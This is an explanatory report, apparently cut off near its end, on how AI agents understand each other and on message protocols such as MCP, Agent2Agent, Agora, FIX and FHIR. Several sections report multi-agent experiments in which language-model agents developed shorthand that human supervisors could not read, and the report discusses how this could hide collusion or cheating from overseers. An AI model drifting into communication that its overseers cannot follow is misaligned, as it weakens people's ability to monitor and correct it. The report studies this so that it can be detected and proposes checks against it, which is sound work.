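The molecule version of MACE shows that two models can both predict well but represent the same inputs differently. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another that makes the same predictions. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas or whether a city has an outbreak.

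Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, both predict pneumonia admissions at two hospitals, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and give every possible outcome the same probability. Alice explains the admissions with a latent Λ<sup>A</sup>, and Bob with some other latent Λ<sup>B</sup>. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent satisfies a condition called mediation, which means that it accounts for everything the two hospitals have in common. Once the latent is known, admissions at one hospital say nothing further about admissions at the other:

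$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. This means that either hospital's data alone are enough to work it out:

$$\Lambda^A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. The proof has two parts:

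1. If Alice's latent can be worked out from either hospital, it is information that the two hospitals share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Alice's.
2. Bob could simply use the first hospital's admissions as his latent, since they trivially satisfy mediation, or use the second hospital's. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be possible to work it out from either hospital alone.

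Suppose each hospital admits about 20 pneumonia patients in a normal week and about 100 in an outbreak, and that nothing else links their admissions. Either hospital's count is enough to tell, almost with certainty, whether there is an outbreak, so "outbreak" is very nearly a natural latent, and any agent that makes the same predictions must represent it in some form. If an outbreak raised admissions only from 20 to 25, a single count would not be enough to tell, and agents would no longer be guaranteed to represent it. There is also no guarantee for a fact that shows up in only one hospital's records, such as whether patients infected others before they had symptoms, though Bob may still represent it.

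The result tolerates small errors in the two conditions, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. In some situations, though, not even an approximate one exists. The assumption of equal predictions is harder to satisfy, and nearly equal predictions may not be enough. A hospital agent and a trading agent mostly predict different things, so the theorem could apply at most to what they both predict, such as public case counts. They must also agree on how to divide those observations into parts. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and finding it could take a great deal of data.

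### From similar representations to successful messages

Two agents with identical representations (overlap and CKA both equal to 1) can still misread every message they exchange if they have learned different codes, like Codes 1 and 2 in the signalling game. Conversely, agents with very different representations can communicate perfectly if their messages only need to distinguish three categories that both agents can tell apart.

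An overall similarity score is therefore a poor substitute for a cross-play test, but examining the models' internal representations can help explain why a pair failed one. Looking for the specific distinction the receiver needs is more useful than comparing everything. Engineers could give the trading model reports of many outbreaks, half of which spread before symptoms appear, and train a simple classifier to separate the two kinds using only the model's internal representations. If the classifier fails on new reports, the model may well lack the distinction, and rewording the warnings will probably not help. If it succeeds, the wording is more likely to be the problem.

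Even then, the model may not use the information. Usama and Chang trained classifiers on one language model's representations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied them to other models. The classifiers were right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% they would have scored by always predicting the more common outcome. But removing this information from the models changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of their answers, depending on the problem set.

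Engineers can check for this by sending the trading agent two warnings that are identical except that in one the disease spreads before symptoms appear, and in the other only afterwards. If the classifier can distinguish them but the agent places the same order both times, the distinction is present in the model but doesn't affect its decision. A dictionary won't fix that, but training the agent on cases where the distinction changes which order is correct might.

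## Check language-model agents for shorthand that outsiders cannot read

Language-model agents already share a human language such as English, so one could argue that incompatible codes are a problem only for small neural networks that start with no language. The experiment by Yao and colleagues supports this argument, since pairs of models from different companies didn't generally do worse than pairs of the same model.

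But a common language only helps while the agents keep using it in the usual way. In experiments from 2026, groups of language-model agents developed shorthand by compressing or redefining ordinary language, and people outside the group couldn't follow it.

In a well-known early case from 2017, Facebook researchers trained much simpler systems, chatbots, to negotiate, and had to adjust the model because the bots were drifting away from human language, according to the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017). SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post, attributes the drift to two bots repeatedly learning from each other with no reward for grammatical English. Their messages turned into repetitive strings that scored well in the negotiation. The researchers changed the training to keep the messages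 humanlike, but news stories wrongly claimed that Facebook had shut the bots down in fear of a secret language.

### Shorthand under time pressure

The best evidence on what causes shorthand comes from GlossoGen, a platform for controlled experiments on how language changes among language-model agents. *AI agents evolve their own languages* (Schmidt Sciences, 2026), a post by three of the GlossoGen researchers, describes GlossoGen's main task, which is a medical emergency. The patient is a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours.

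1. The Veyru falls ill. One agent is with it and can observe its symptoms, but knows nothing about Veyru medicine.
2. A second agent, the doctor, knows the medicine but can't observe the patient.
3. The first agent reports symptoms, the doctor sends instructions, and the first agent reports how the Veyru responds. The longer they take to communicate, the sicker it gets.
4. Between rounds, the agents may get a "postmortem" stage in which they can agree on conventions for later.

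The platform also includes a spot-the-differences game, in which agents developed a language of their own under pressure too.

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents moved so far from English that people couldn't understand them. In one reported case, a 151-character instruction shrank to five characters. The agents developed a new language only when they were under pressure to be efficient, had a postmortem stage and ran on strong enough models. Weaker models didn't develop one, but they could learn one that stronger models had developed.

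If a short form saves 146 characters per use and the agents need 300 characters to agree on it, it produces a net saving from the third use. During a rescue, the agents would have to exchange those 300 characters while the patient got worse. If they can agree on the short form in the postmortem between rounds, it saves time from its first use. By the same reasoning, agents that exchange thousands of similar messages a day have much more to gain from shorthand than a hospital agent that sends a trading agent one warning a month.

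A five-character message can still be precise. There are 26<sup>5</sup>, or about 11.9 million, possible five-letter codes, far more than any doctor needs. But the short form loses redundancy. A reader can usually guess a missing word in a long English sentence, but has no clues to the meaning of an unfamiliar five-letter code.

The languages were also compositional. A message's meaning depended on the meanings of its parts, and the agents could build new words from existing pieces. This makes a language easier to learn. If an instruction names one of five organs, one of six treatments and one of four doses, there are 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 possible instructions, but a newcomer needs to learn only 5 + 6 + 4 = 15 parts to understand them all, including any that nobody has sent before.

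Newcomers learned the languages from usage alone and took an active part in learning them. An earlier simulation, *Searching for Structure* (2024), is consistent with this. Language models playing a referential game added some structure to artificial languages that had started with none, and passing a language from one generation of agents to the next made it easier to learn.

These results are encouraging for an agent that joins a team and can watch its messages for a while, but less so for a trading agent that receives an occasional warning, because it sees too few examples to learn from. GlossoGen tested cooperation on a shared task, so its results don't show how specialists in unrelated fields would fare.

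Some developers want this kind of compression. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes a method in which language models invent compact symbol systems for their own reasoning and keep those that give correct answers with less text. By design, the method does not take into account whether people can read the result. Shorthand has also appeared outside experiments designed to study it. Schmidt Sciences notes that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents developed shorthand and shared conventions on a message board.

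### Slang in simulated towns

Agents can also develop shorthand without strong time pressure. Emergence, an AI company in New York, runs simulated towns where agents hold roles, earn money, vote and remember earlier events. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) introduce the platform in *Emergence World* and argue that most evaluations of agents, like exams, last minutes or hours and so miss changes in behaviour that take weeks.

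The language findings come from the company's second experiment, which ran eight worlds of ten agents each for 16 days. Seven worlds ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed several. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, gives the share of messages the researchers couldn't understand. In the first three worlds below, that share rose to these levels within days.

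| Model | Messages the researchers couldn't understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | nearly 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | under 5% for almost the whole run |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | under 5% for almost the whole run |

The seventh single-model world, which ran on Grok 4.3, collapsed on the fourth day.

These percentages depend on who was reading. A reviewer who had followed a world from its first day would probably understand more than one who opened the log on the tenth day, and a central banker might understand talk of "demurrage" (a charge for holding money) better than a programmer would. The figures are better evidence that some worlds became hard to follow than of how hard they were to follow.

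A term typically began with one agent. Others adopted it and soon used it without explanation. Researchers could work out some terms from how the agents used them. In the GPT world, "clean null" came to mean that someone had verified that there was no signal (863 uses). In the Claude world, "name-first" meant taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it (1,065 uses). SmarterArticles points out that this experiment gave the agents a reputation system, so they had more occasion to develop words for trust. Hospital agents would probably coin shorthand for admissions, beds and test results, which an outsider would also need to know about.

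Counting new expressions doesn't measure how hard a log is to read. The most repeated phrase in the press accounts, a warning that the ledger remembers what agents do, appeared about 5,000 times. It came from agents running on Mistral, whose world was among the easiest to read. People can understand that phrase at once, but even one use of "clean null" can confuse them.

Mixing models may reduce jargon, but the evidence is thin. Downes (2026), commenting on Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026), writes that agents adopted less slang when different models took part. Yet agents in the mixed world came up with "cold read", meaning an independent check used to settle disputes, and used it 1,472 times, more often than agents in the GPT and Claude worlds used the terms above.

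Even a clear drop in opaque messages wouldn't show that mixing models caused it. Suppose a mixed world had equal numbers of agents running on each of the six models in the table, and every agent wrote just as it did when all the agents ran on the same model. About 29% of messages would be opaque, well below the figures for Gemini, GPT and Claude, even though mixing had no effect. A fair test would compare the mixed world with this average.

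A more basic limit is that Emergence ran each world only once, as Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the Naming Game, points out. A term that one agent coins early can shape everything that follows, so ten agents talking to each other for 16 days don't count as ten independent observations. In a second run, the Gemini world might have stayed readable, or the Qwen world might have become unreadable. The experiment shows that this sort of language can arise, but not how often it does or which models are most prone to it. Emergence also analysed its own environment, and as of September 2026 it had not released the full transcripts that others would need to check the language findings.

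Repeated interaction, memory and a need to coordinate are enough to explain why the agents would stop spelling everything out. Contrary to some headlines, the experiment does not show that they were trying to exclude people. Baronchelli notes that the agents have not been shown to hide their conversations deliberately or to invent an entirely new language.

Emergence ran existing commercial models, so the shorthand presumably built up in the agents' conversations and memories, not through further training as in the Facebook case. A model could therefore write plain English in every test before release and become hard to follow after a week of working with the same agents. Erasing its memory might restore plain English, but the agent would be unable to read its team's messages until it relearned the terms.

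### Unreadable to people or to other agents

A message that people can't read may be clear to another agent, and the reverse is also possible. Evidence that people can't read a message therefore doesn't show that agents can't, and most of the 2026 evidence is about people.

In GlossoGen, people couldn't understand the languages but new agents could learn them. The percentages from Emergence World count only messages that researchers failed to follow, so they don't show whether an agent from the Claude world could have read the GPT world's log. In the invented power-cut example, the reverse happened, because "stable" was plain English to people but another agent misread it.

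The two failures harm different people. If supervisors can't read a log, they may miss collusion or cheating, or be unable to find the cause of an error. Schmidt Sciences adds that a person may be unable to take over from an agent when needed, which it calls a loss of interoperability. If a trading agent can't read a hospital agent's warnings, it may place the wrong order even though the hospital's own staff can read them.

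### Whether separate groups choose the same words

Shorthand would do little harm if every group of agents invented the same one. Two groups running on the same model might well do so, since they share vocabulary and tendencies. Experiments since 2025 have tested how groups of language models choose among equally good words.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a version of the Naming Game in which agents choose words from a fixed list. A match raises both players' scores by more than a mismatch lowers them, and the scoring does not reward agreement across the whole group.

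City St George's, University of London, reports in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* that groups of agents reached a consensus. The groups also favoured certain words even when individual agents had shown no preference, which the researchers call collective bias.

Critics objected that such results could equally come from the models' training data, and that repeating a word that has just worked is trivial for a model. The researchers answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that repeating a successful word doesn't guarantee consensus, because sticking with a word that worked locally can make wider agreement harder.

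For someone connecting two groups, the source of a preference matters less than whether both groups have it. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the first group settles on word *i*, and *q*<sub>i</sub> the probability that the second does. If the groups have no contact, the chance that they settle on the same word is

$$P(\text{match})=\sum_i p_i\,q_i$$

With ten words and no bias, this is 10%. If both groups settle on the same favourite 70% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the other nine, it rises to 0.7² + 9 × (0.3/9)² = 50%. But if they have different favourites, it falls to about 6%, which is worse than with no bias at all. (These probabilities are invented.)

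Groups of agents may favour different words even when they use the same model. Baronchelli reports that changing the number of agents can strengthen a bias, create one or reverse the preference that agents show individually. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) adds that the effects vary nonlinearly with group size and differ between models. So a hospital with 100 agents might favour different words from a trading desk with ten, and a pilot with five agents may be a poor guide to the vocabulary of the full system.

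Agents within a group may not even agree with each other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), language-model agents played in networks. After about 200 rounds, the median run had three or fewer competing conventions left, but only a minority of runs had settled on one. A trading agent connected to such a group might have to learn two or three terms for the same thing.

A small group of agents that always use an alternative to an established word can also get the whole population to switch, once the group exceeds a critical fraction. If a hospital adds agents from another supplier that keep to their own terms, the rest may adopt those terms without any decision by the staff. An outsider that had learned the old terms would then have to learn the new ones.

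In all these experiments, agents can only choose a name from a list. The experiments are good evidence that groups can settle on arbitrary words, but they can't show how often groups give a word a new meaning, which is the more dangerous change for an outsider.

### Compression, new meanings and empty jargon

People can fail to understand a message for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different response. The examples in this table are invented.

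| | Message from the hospital agent | Intended meaning | Likely response of an outside agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | "SP+3 W4" | Three new cases of severe pneumonia in ward 4 | Asks, or guesses |
| New meaning | "Ward 4 is quiet" | Ward 4 has stopped sending data | Concludes that ward 4 has no cases |
| Empty jargon | "Ward 4 holds the fever's true shape" | Nothing definite | Ignores it, or invents a meaning |

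Compressed language keeps the information but leaves out the words that would explain it. One Claude agent in Emergence World described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". SmarterArticles explains that this meant the paper had survived three independent reviews. Anyone who knows that a "cold read" is a check by somebody with no stake in the result can work out most of the phrase.

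New meanings are harder to notice because the words look familiar. In ordinary English, "cold read" can mean an actor's unrehearsed performance of a script or a fortune-teller's trick. An agent that relies on either of these meanings could silently misread a message that uses the term for an independent check.

Empty jargon is technical language without a clear referent, so it has no definite meaning to recover. Baronchelli lists it with compression and shared metaphors among the causes of opacity in Emergence World. "Mouthless action-change", which even the researchers couldn't decipher, might be an example, though it might also be a compressed phrase that nobody has worked out how to expand. Tony Thorne, who runs a slang archive at King's College London, compared the transcripts to *Finnegans Wake* and found a mixture of poetic language, technical language and ordinary metaphor. A single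 message can easily contain compression, shared metaphor and empty jargon.

Engineers can test whether a phrase is empty jargon by deleting it from a sample of messages and giving the edited messages to copies of the agents that normally receive them. If the copies act the same, the phrase probably carries no information that the receivers use. If deleting a word such as "quiet" changes what they do, the word means something to them, and the next step is to find out what.

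### Checks for a working system

Four checks can show whether a group's language is becoming unreadable to outsiders. They complement a partner-swap test, which can't show whether the agents' language will change afterwards. Messages in some Emergence worlds became opaque within days, so it makes sense to run the checks daily for the first week after agents start working together, and perhaps weekly after that.

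**Message length over time** is the easiest check and a good way to detect compression. An instruction that shrinks from 151 characters to five loses 97% of its length. Engineers should compare messages about similar events, since messages also get shorter when there is less to report. Even then, a fall in length doesn't prove there is a problem, because agents may simply have stopped adding pleasantries. Messages can also become harder for outsiders to understand without getting shorter. The word "quiet" takes up the same space whether it describes a silent ward or an empty one, and stock phrases like the one about the ledger make messages longer.

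**Undefined terms.** Engineers can list words and phrases that have become much more common since the agents started and don't appear in any agreed glossary. For example, a program could easily flag "cold read" if it appeared twice in the first 10,000 messages and 180 times in the latest 10,000. Engineers should count phrases as well as single words, since "cold" and "read" are both ordinary words. Broader measures of word variety may also help. *CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the quality and linguistic diversity of conversations between language-model agents.

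This check will miss a common word that changes its meaning without becoming more frequent. Asking a general language model to list the unfamiliar terms may not help much, since the model Keng and Sun tested often missed everyday words with a special clinical meaning.

The most informative check is to measure **a fresh reader's accuracy** by giving messages to a reader that hasn't seen the earlier conversation and asking which action each one calls for. The invented result below covers 100 warnings from the first week and 100 from the eighth, with four possible actions.

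| Reader | Week 1 | Week 8 | Week 8 with a glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital agent with its memory | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Same model without the memory | 90% | 84% | 91% |
| Trading agent | 86% | 55% | 82% |
| Person at the trading desk | 88% | 40% | 85% |

The trading agent's accuracy fell by 31 points. For two separate samples of 100 messages, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86\times 0.14}{100}+\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{100}}\approx 0.061$$

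or about six points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The hospital agent did as well in week 8 as in week 1, which suggests that the later warnings weren't simply harder.

The drop for the same model without its memory is only six points, which could easily be chance. A model may be good at guessing shorthand that it would have invented itself. Engineers who used only a fresh copy of the hospital's model would have missed the problem, so the test should include the agent that will receive the messages. It should also include a person if people have to supervise the link. In this example the person did worse than the trading agent, and testing only one of them would not have shown how well the other understood the messages.

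GlossoGen suggests that agents can learn shorthand from seeing it used. Repeating the test after showing the trading agent 10 or 50 earlier messages would also show whether it sees enough examples to do so. If its accuracy recovers after ten messages, sending it a few old warnings with each new one may be enough.

The log should come with a glossary, because a complete record of messages is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the terms meant. As Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, put it, "observability is not the same thing as understandability". Each glossary entry should give the term, its meaning, an example, the agents that use it and when they started using it. It should also state the misreading to avoid. For example, an entry for "quiet" should say that it describes a ward that has stopped sending data, and that it doesn't mean the ward has no cases.

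The dates matter because meanings change. If "quiet" meant "no cases" until March and "no data" afterwards, an investigator who applies the current glossary to February's messages will read "no cases" as "no data". Engineers should keep old entries and mark when they stopped applying.

The agents can draft the glossary, since they use the terms, but a confident definition may still be wrong. The fresh reader offers a way to check the definitions. In the table, the glossary raised the trading agent's accuracy in week 8 from 55% to 82%, close to where it had started, so most of the definitions must have been useful. If accuracy had stayed at 55%, the definitions might have been wrong, the phrases might have been empty, or the warnings might have stopped including a fact the trading agent needed.

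## Choose a message format and a shared vocabulary

A glossary helps outsiders read shorthand that agents have already developed. Engineers who connect two fields can also choose the format of messages between them in advance. They have four main options, shown here with an invented report of pneumonia cases.

| Option | Message | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "We have 14 confirmed cases, up from 5 yesterday" | Can express anything, including doubts | The reader has to work out what "confirmed" means |
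| Fixed schema | confirmed_cases: 14 | Programs can check and process it cheaply | Carries only the facts its designers foresaw |
| Shared vocabulary | confirmed_cases: 14, with a link to an agreed definition | Both sides can look up the same definition | People have to agree on it and keep it up to date |
| Negotiated protocol | Whatever the two agents agree on | Needs little human work for each new pair | The agents may read their agreement differently |

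Engineers can combine these, for example by attaching an agreed definition to each field of a schema.

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in message formats between versatility (how much agents can express), efficiency (how few resources each message uses) and portability (how little work it takes to support the format). Open Banking, a British standard for exchanging account data, is portable because it uses a fixed set of familiar concepts, but it only covers banking. Free text covers any subject, but a language model has to process every message and detect mismatches, such as a request for a temperature in Fahrenheit when its own weather tool reports Celsius.

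### An agreed envelope: KQML and FIPA-ACL

KQML, which dates from the early 1990s, separates a message's content from an envelope that describes it. The envelope starts with a speech act, meaning what the sender is doing by sending the message, such as asking or telling. *The KQML Language* uses the example of a query about the price of IBM shares.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Speech act | ask-one | Asks for a single answer |
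| Content | (PRICE IBM ?price) | The question, with ?price as the blank to fill in |
| Receiver | stock-server | The agent that should answer |
| Language | LPROLOG | The formal language of the content |
| Ontology | NYSE-TICKS | The vocabulary that defines PRICE |

Changing the speech act turns the same content into a request for every future change in the price. The software that handled KQML messages needed only to find where the content began and ended, not interpret it, so the envelope could be used for any subject.

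It also left the meaning of PRICE entirely to the ontology, which the message names but doesn't contain. Suppose one agent takes PRICE to be the price of the last trade and another takes it to be the lowest price at which anyone will now sell. Both can write NYSE-TICKS in the ontology field, and every message between them will be well formed. KQML's designers knew that a shared message format wasn't enough. Finin, Labrou and Mayfield point out in *KQML as an agent communication language* that a physicist and a car enthusiast understand velocity differently and need a common language to discuss fast cars.

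The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an industry and university group that had 56 members in 2002, created FIPA-ACL. Its message standard has 13 fields, of which only the speech act is compulsory (FIPA, 2002). Agents may leave out the ontology if their community already understands it, which is reasonable inside one hospital but risky between domains, where each side may think its own meaning is the obvious one. FIPA (2002) notes that sender and receiver may interpret parts of the content differently. An agent that can't process a field can reply "not understood". That helps when the agent notices a failure, but a trading agent that takes "exposure" to mean money at stake has no reason to send that reply, even if the sender meant something else.

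Developers had not fully agreed on the envelope either. By 1998 KQML had split into dialects, and agents from different suppliers could interpret even basic speech acts differently. FIPA-ACL defined its speech acts more formally, in terms of beliefs and intentions. For instance, an agent that informs another of something must intend the other to believe it. But testers couldn't observe an agent's intentions from outside, so they couldn't establish whether it was using the speech act correctly.

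Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* that the two languages also lacked internet-wide addresses, verifiable identities and rules for governing a large network, and remained mostly research prototypes. Because of these other problems, the languages' history is weak evidence about whether a well-supported shared vocabulary would fail.

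### Current protocols: MCP, Agent2Agent and NLIP

The three protocols below are all recent standards or widely used specifications. None of them defines the terms of a particular field.

| Protocol | What it standardises | Status in late 2026 | Who defines domain terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent finds and uses tools and data | Latest version from July 2026 | The developer of each tool |
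| Agent2Agent | How agents describe themselves and exchange tasks and results | First stable version from March 2026 | The agents or their developers |
| Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) | How agents exchange text, images and other data | A published standard since December 2025 | Each agent, in its own vocabulary |

MCP is the most widely used way to connect agents to tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, though one user can account for many downloads. In the format set out in Model Context Protocol (2025), a developer gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for its inputs and, optionally, one for its outputs. One example in Model Context Protocol (2026) is a weather tool. The schema requires its only input, "location", to be text, and a short description explains that this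 should be a city name or zip code. A hospital could likewise publish a tool that returns a whole number called "new cases", with a clear description of that number, a vague one or none.

In the July version, a tool that needs more information can ask for it, and the agent then repeats its request with the answer attached. A hospital tool could use this to ask the trading agent whether it needs confirmed or suspected cases, but the tool's developer would have to anticipate the question.

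Agent2Agent, which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, lists four things that it standardises:

- an agent card, which describes what an agent can do and how to reach it
- a task, with an identifier and a record of its progress
- a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data
- an artifact, the result of the task.

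IBM's competing protocol merged into Agent2Agent in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. By April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported Agent2Agent, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). This support makes it more likely that a hospital agent and a trading agent can exchange messages. But if the hospital agent's card lists "outbreak alerts", the trading agent still doesn't know how many cases count as an outbreak.

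Ecma International, a standards body, published NLIP on 10 December 2025 as five standards and a technical report. Agents using NLIP don't need a shared ontology because a generative model on each side translates incoming text, images or other data into that agent's own vocabulary. A hospital can therefore update its terms without waiting for the traders. But like other translators, the model can't convey a distinction that the receiving agent's vocabulary lacks.

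General protocols sensibly leave domain terms open, because no committee could define the terms of every field that might use them. Newer proposals do the same. *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2025) proposes three universal message types, for plans, actions and observations, and leaves the domain content to extensions. It also requires a digital signature on every message, which added only 0.03 milliseconds of delay in the paper's tests. A signature can prove that a warning came from the hospital and that nobody altered it, but not that the receiver will understand it.

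### Agora: agents that write their own protocols

Marro and colleagues propose a system, Agora, in which agents use ordinary language for rare exchanges and negotiate a cheaper format for frequent ones. In one demonstration, an agent that manages bookings for guided tours of London needs forecasts from a weather agent.

1. The booking agent asks for a forecast in ordinary language and gets an answer in ordinary language. Both agents use their language models to handle the exchange.
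2. As the cost of these calls adds up, the booking agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable protocol. It doesn't, so the two negotiate one.
3. They record the result in a protocol document, a plain-text description of everything an agent needs to follow the protocol. The request consists of a place and a date. The reply gives the temperature in Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of four conditions (sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy).
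4. Each agent writes a routine, a program that handles its side of the exchange without using the language model.
5. Later requests carry the document's hash, a code computed from its text, and a link to the document. An agent that doesn't have the document can download it and check that the hash matches.
6. If a routine fails, the agents go back to ordinary language.

Negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043, and an exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020 on average. If running the routines costs almost nothing, the agents save money from the third exchange onwards, because three exchanges in ordinary language would have cost $0.060.

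A larger demonstration had 85 assistants and 15 agents that offered services such as taxis and hotel bookings. They ran on three language models and shared their protocol documents. Handling 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and nearly five times as much, $36.23, with ordinary language alone. The models date from 2024 and prices have changed since, so the ratio is more informative than the dollar amounts. The ratio also depends on how often requests repeat, and some assistants sent far more requests than others, which gave their routines more use.

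These savings are in cost, and a routine built on a misunderstanding will keep repeating it at the same low cost. Agora makes some misunderstandings less likely because agents can download the definitions, not just see a vocabulary's name. If someone edits the definition of "confirmed" in a protocol document, its hash changes, and a routine written for the old version no longer matches. But a matching hash shows only that both agents have the same text. They may still interpret it differently, and if a hospital changes how it counts cases without editing the document, the hash stays the same.

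A negotiated protocol may also leave out what later users need. The weather protocol has no category for fog, which probably matters little to a walking tour. If an airport's agent reused the document to avoid negotiating, the replies would give it no information about fog.

Few protocols so far let agents negotiate new schemas while running, as Agora does. In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) compared nine protocols selected in mid-2025. Only Agora and the Agent Network Protocol had this feature, and Agora wasn't ready for production use. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, also judged Agora to be at a very early stage and warned that it might fail to win wide acceptance, as FIPA's standards had.

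Sander and colleagues' conclusion that negotiation severely reduces efficiency and the savings in the demonstrations can both be true. Agents negotiate at the start, which is wasteful for a single exchange but worthwhile for a thousand similar ones. Sander and colleagues expect several protocols to survive in layers, with rigid ones like MCP for calling tools and negotiable ones like Agora for long, complex exchanges.

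### The languages that trading and medicine already have

Trading and medicine had detailed languages for messages between computers long before language-model agents existed. Banks, brokers and funds send each other orders in FIX (Financial Information eXchange), where a message is a list of numbered fields. For example, `35=D` marks a new order, `55=XYZ` names the share, `54=2` means sell, and `38=1000` gives the number of shares. Every firm that follows the standard reads `54=2` as an instruction to sell.

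Hospitals increasingly exchange records in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organisation HL7. FHIR divides a record into units such as a patient, an observation or a diagnosis. It mainly supplies the structure, and clinical terminologies supply many of the terms. These include LOINC for laboratory tests, SNOMED CT, which has codes for clinical findings, and ICD-10, which classifies diagnoses for statistics and billing. One hospital can record pneumonia as SNOMED CT code 233604007, and any other hospital that uses SNOMED CT can look up the same concept.

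So each field can already fix the meaning of many of its own terms, but problems begin when a message crosses from one field to the other. Suppose a hospital reports 14 confirmed cases of pneumonia in the 24 hours to 8 a.m. on 3 March. The figure is preliminary, the disease seems to spread before symptoms appear, and the hospital puts the probability of a spreading outbreak at 70%. FIX has no message type for outbreaks, and the closest is its News message, which has a headline, free text and a few coded fields.

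| Fact | In FHIR | In a FIX News message | Lost from the coded fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | SNOMED CT code | Words | The disease |
| 14 cases | Number with a unit | Words | The count and its unit |
| Confirmed | Status code on each diagnosis | Words | The difference from suspected cases |
| 24 hours to 8 a.m. | Start and end times | Time when the news originated | The period that the count covers |
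| Preliminary | Status code | Words | The warning that the figure may change |
| Spreads before symptoms | Note, or a locally agreed code | Words | The fact that matters most for airline shares |
| 70% probability | Number in a risk assessment | Words | The uncertainty |
| Affected companies | Nothing | Share symbols | Nothing, but somebody has to add them |

A language model can read the words, so it need not lose any information. A conventional trading program that reads just the coded fields can extract only which airlines the news is about and when it originated.

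The hospital didn't mention the airlines, so whoever fills in their share symbols is predicting which companies the disease will hurt. The trading agent could easily mistake this prediction for part of the hospital's report, so the message should show who added it.

Even FHIR's code for "confirmed" is imprecise, because its definition accepts either diagnostic or clinical evidence. When Hubei began to count patients without a positive laboratory test, the old and new cases could all have carried the same code. FHIR has a separate field for the evidence behind a diagnosis, but the sender has to fill it in, and a total of 14 cases doesn't show how many rest on each kind of evidence.

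Engineers could avoid all these losses by putting the complete FHIR record inside the FIX message as raw data. This would preserve the information but not translate it, so the trading agent would need to understand FHIR and the clinical codes.

### Mapping and gateway agents

A mapping links terms in one vocabulary to terms in another and records how they are related. FHIR has a standard format for mappings, which can mark a term as equivalent to, broader than or narrower than its counterpart. These labels matter because many terms translate accurately in only one direction. Suppose a hospital distinguishes bacterial from viral pneumonia and an insurer has only "pneumonia". Both of the hospital's terms translate correctly into the insurer's. But if the hospital's purchasing agent receives the insurer's "pneumonia", it can't tell whether to order antibiotics, which don't work against viruses.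 Marking the insurer's term as broader signals that the agent should ask which type is meant instead of choosing one.

Meaning can also drift when a term is translated through a chain of near matches. A hospital might call a case "severe" if the patient needs intensive care. A public health agency might translate this as "serious", which it uses for anyone admitted to hospital, and an insurer might translate that as "costly". Each step looks acceptable, but a costly case may involve no intensive care.

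Engineers could build a mapping in five steps:

1. Start with the facts on the receiver's requirement list. SNOMED CT has more than 350,000 concepts, and a trading agent may need 20 of them.
2. Ask a language model to propose a match for each term.
3. Have a specialist from each field check the match, label the relation and mark any term that has no counterpart.
4. Test the mapping on messages where two plausible readings lead to different actions.
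5. Record which version of each vocabulary the mapping uses, and repeat the checks when either one changes.

A gateway agent uses the mapping to translate messages between two fields. It reads the hospital's warning in FHIR, checks that it is complete, translates what it can, and passes on both the original and the translation. When a term has no counterpart, the gateway can ask the hospital agent about it or refer the message to a person. The hospital's agents can keep their own code for everything else.

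The gateway is also a good place to remove patients' details and limit what the trading agent may do with a warning. Sander and colleagues found that the protocols they examined mostly lacked privacy safeguards and ways to enforce policies, so someone has to add these separately.

The main risk of using a gateway is that every message depends on the same translator. If the gateway translates "suspected" as "confirmed", all the receivers will get the same wrong report, and comparing their copies won't reveal the error. If the gateway attaches the original message to each translation, a second agent can check a sample of them.

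### How many translators ten fields need

With ten fields, a translator for every direction between every pair makes

$$10\times 9=90$$

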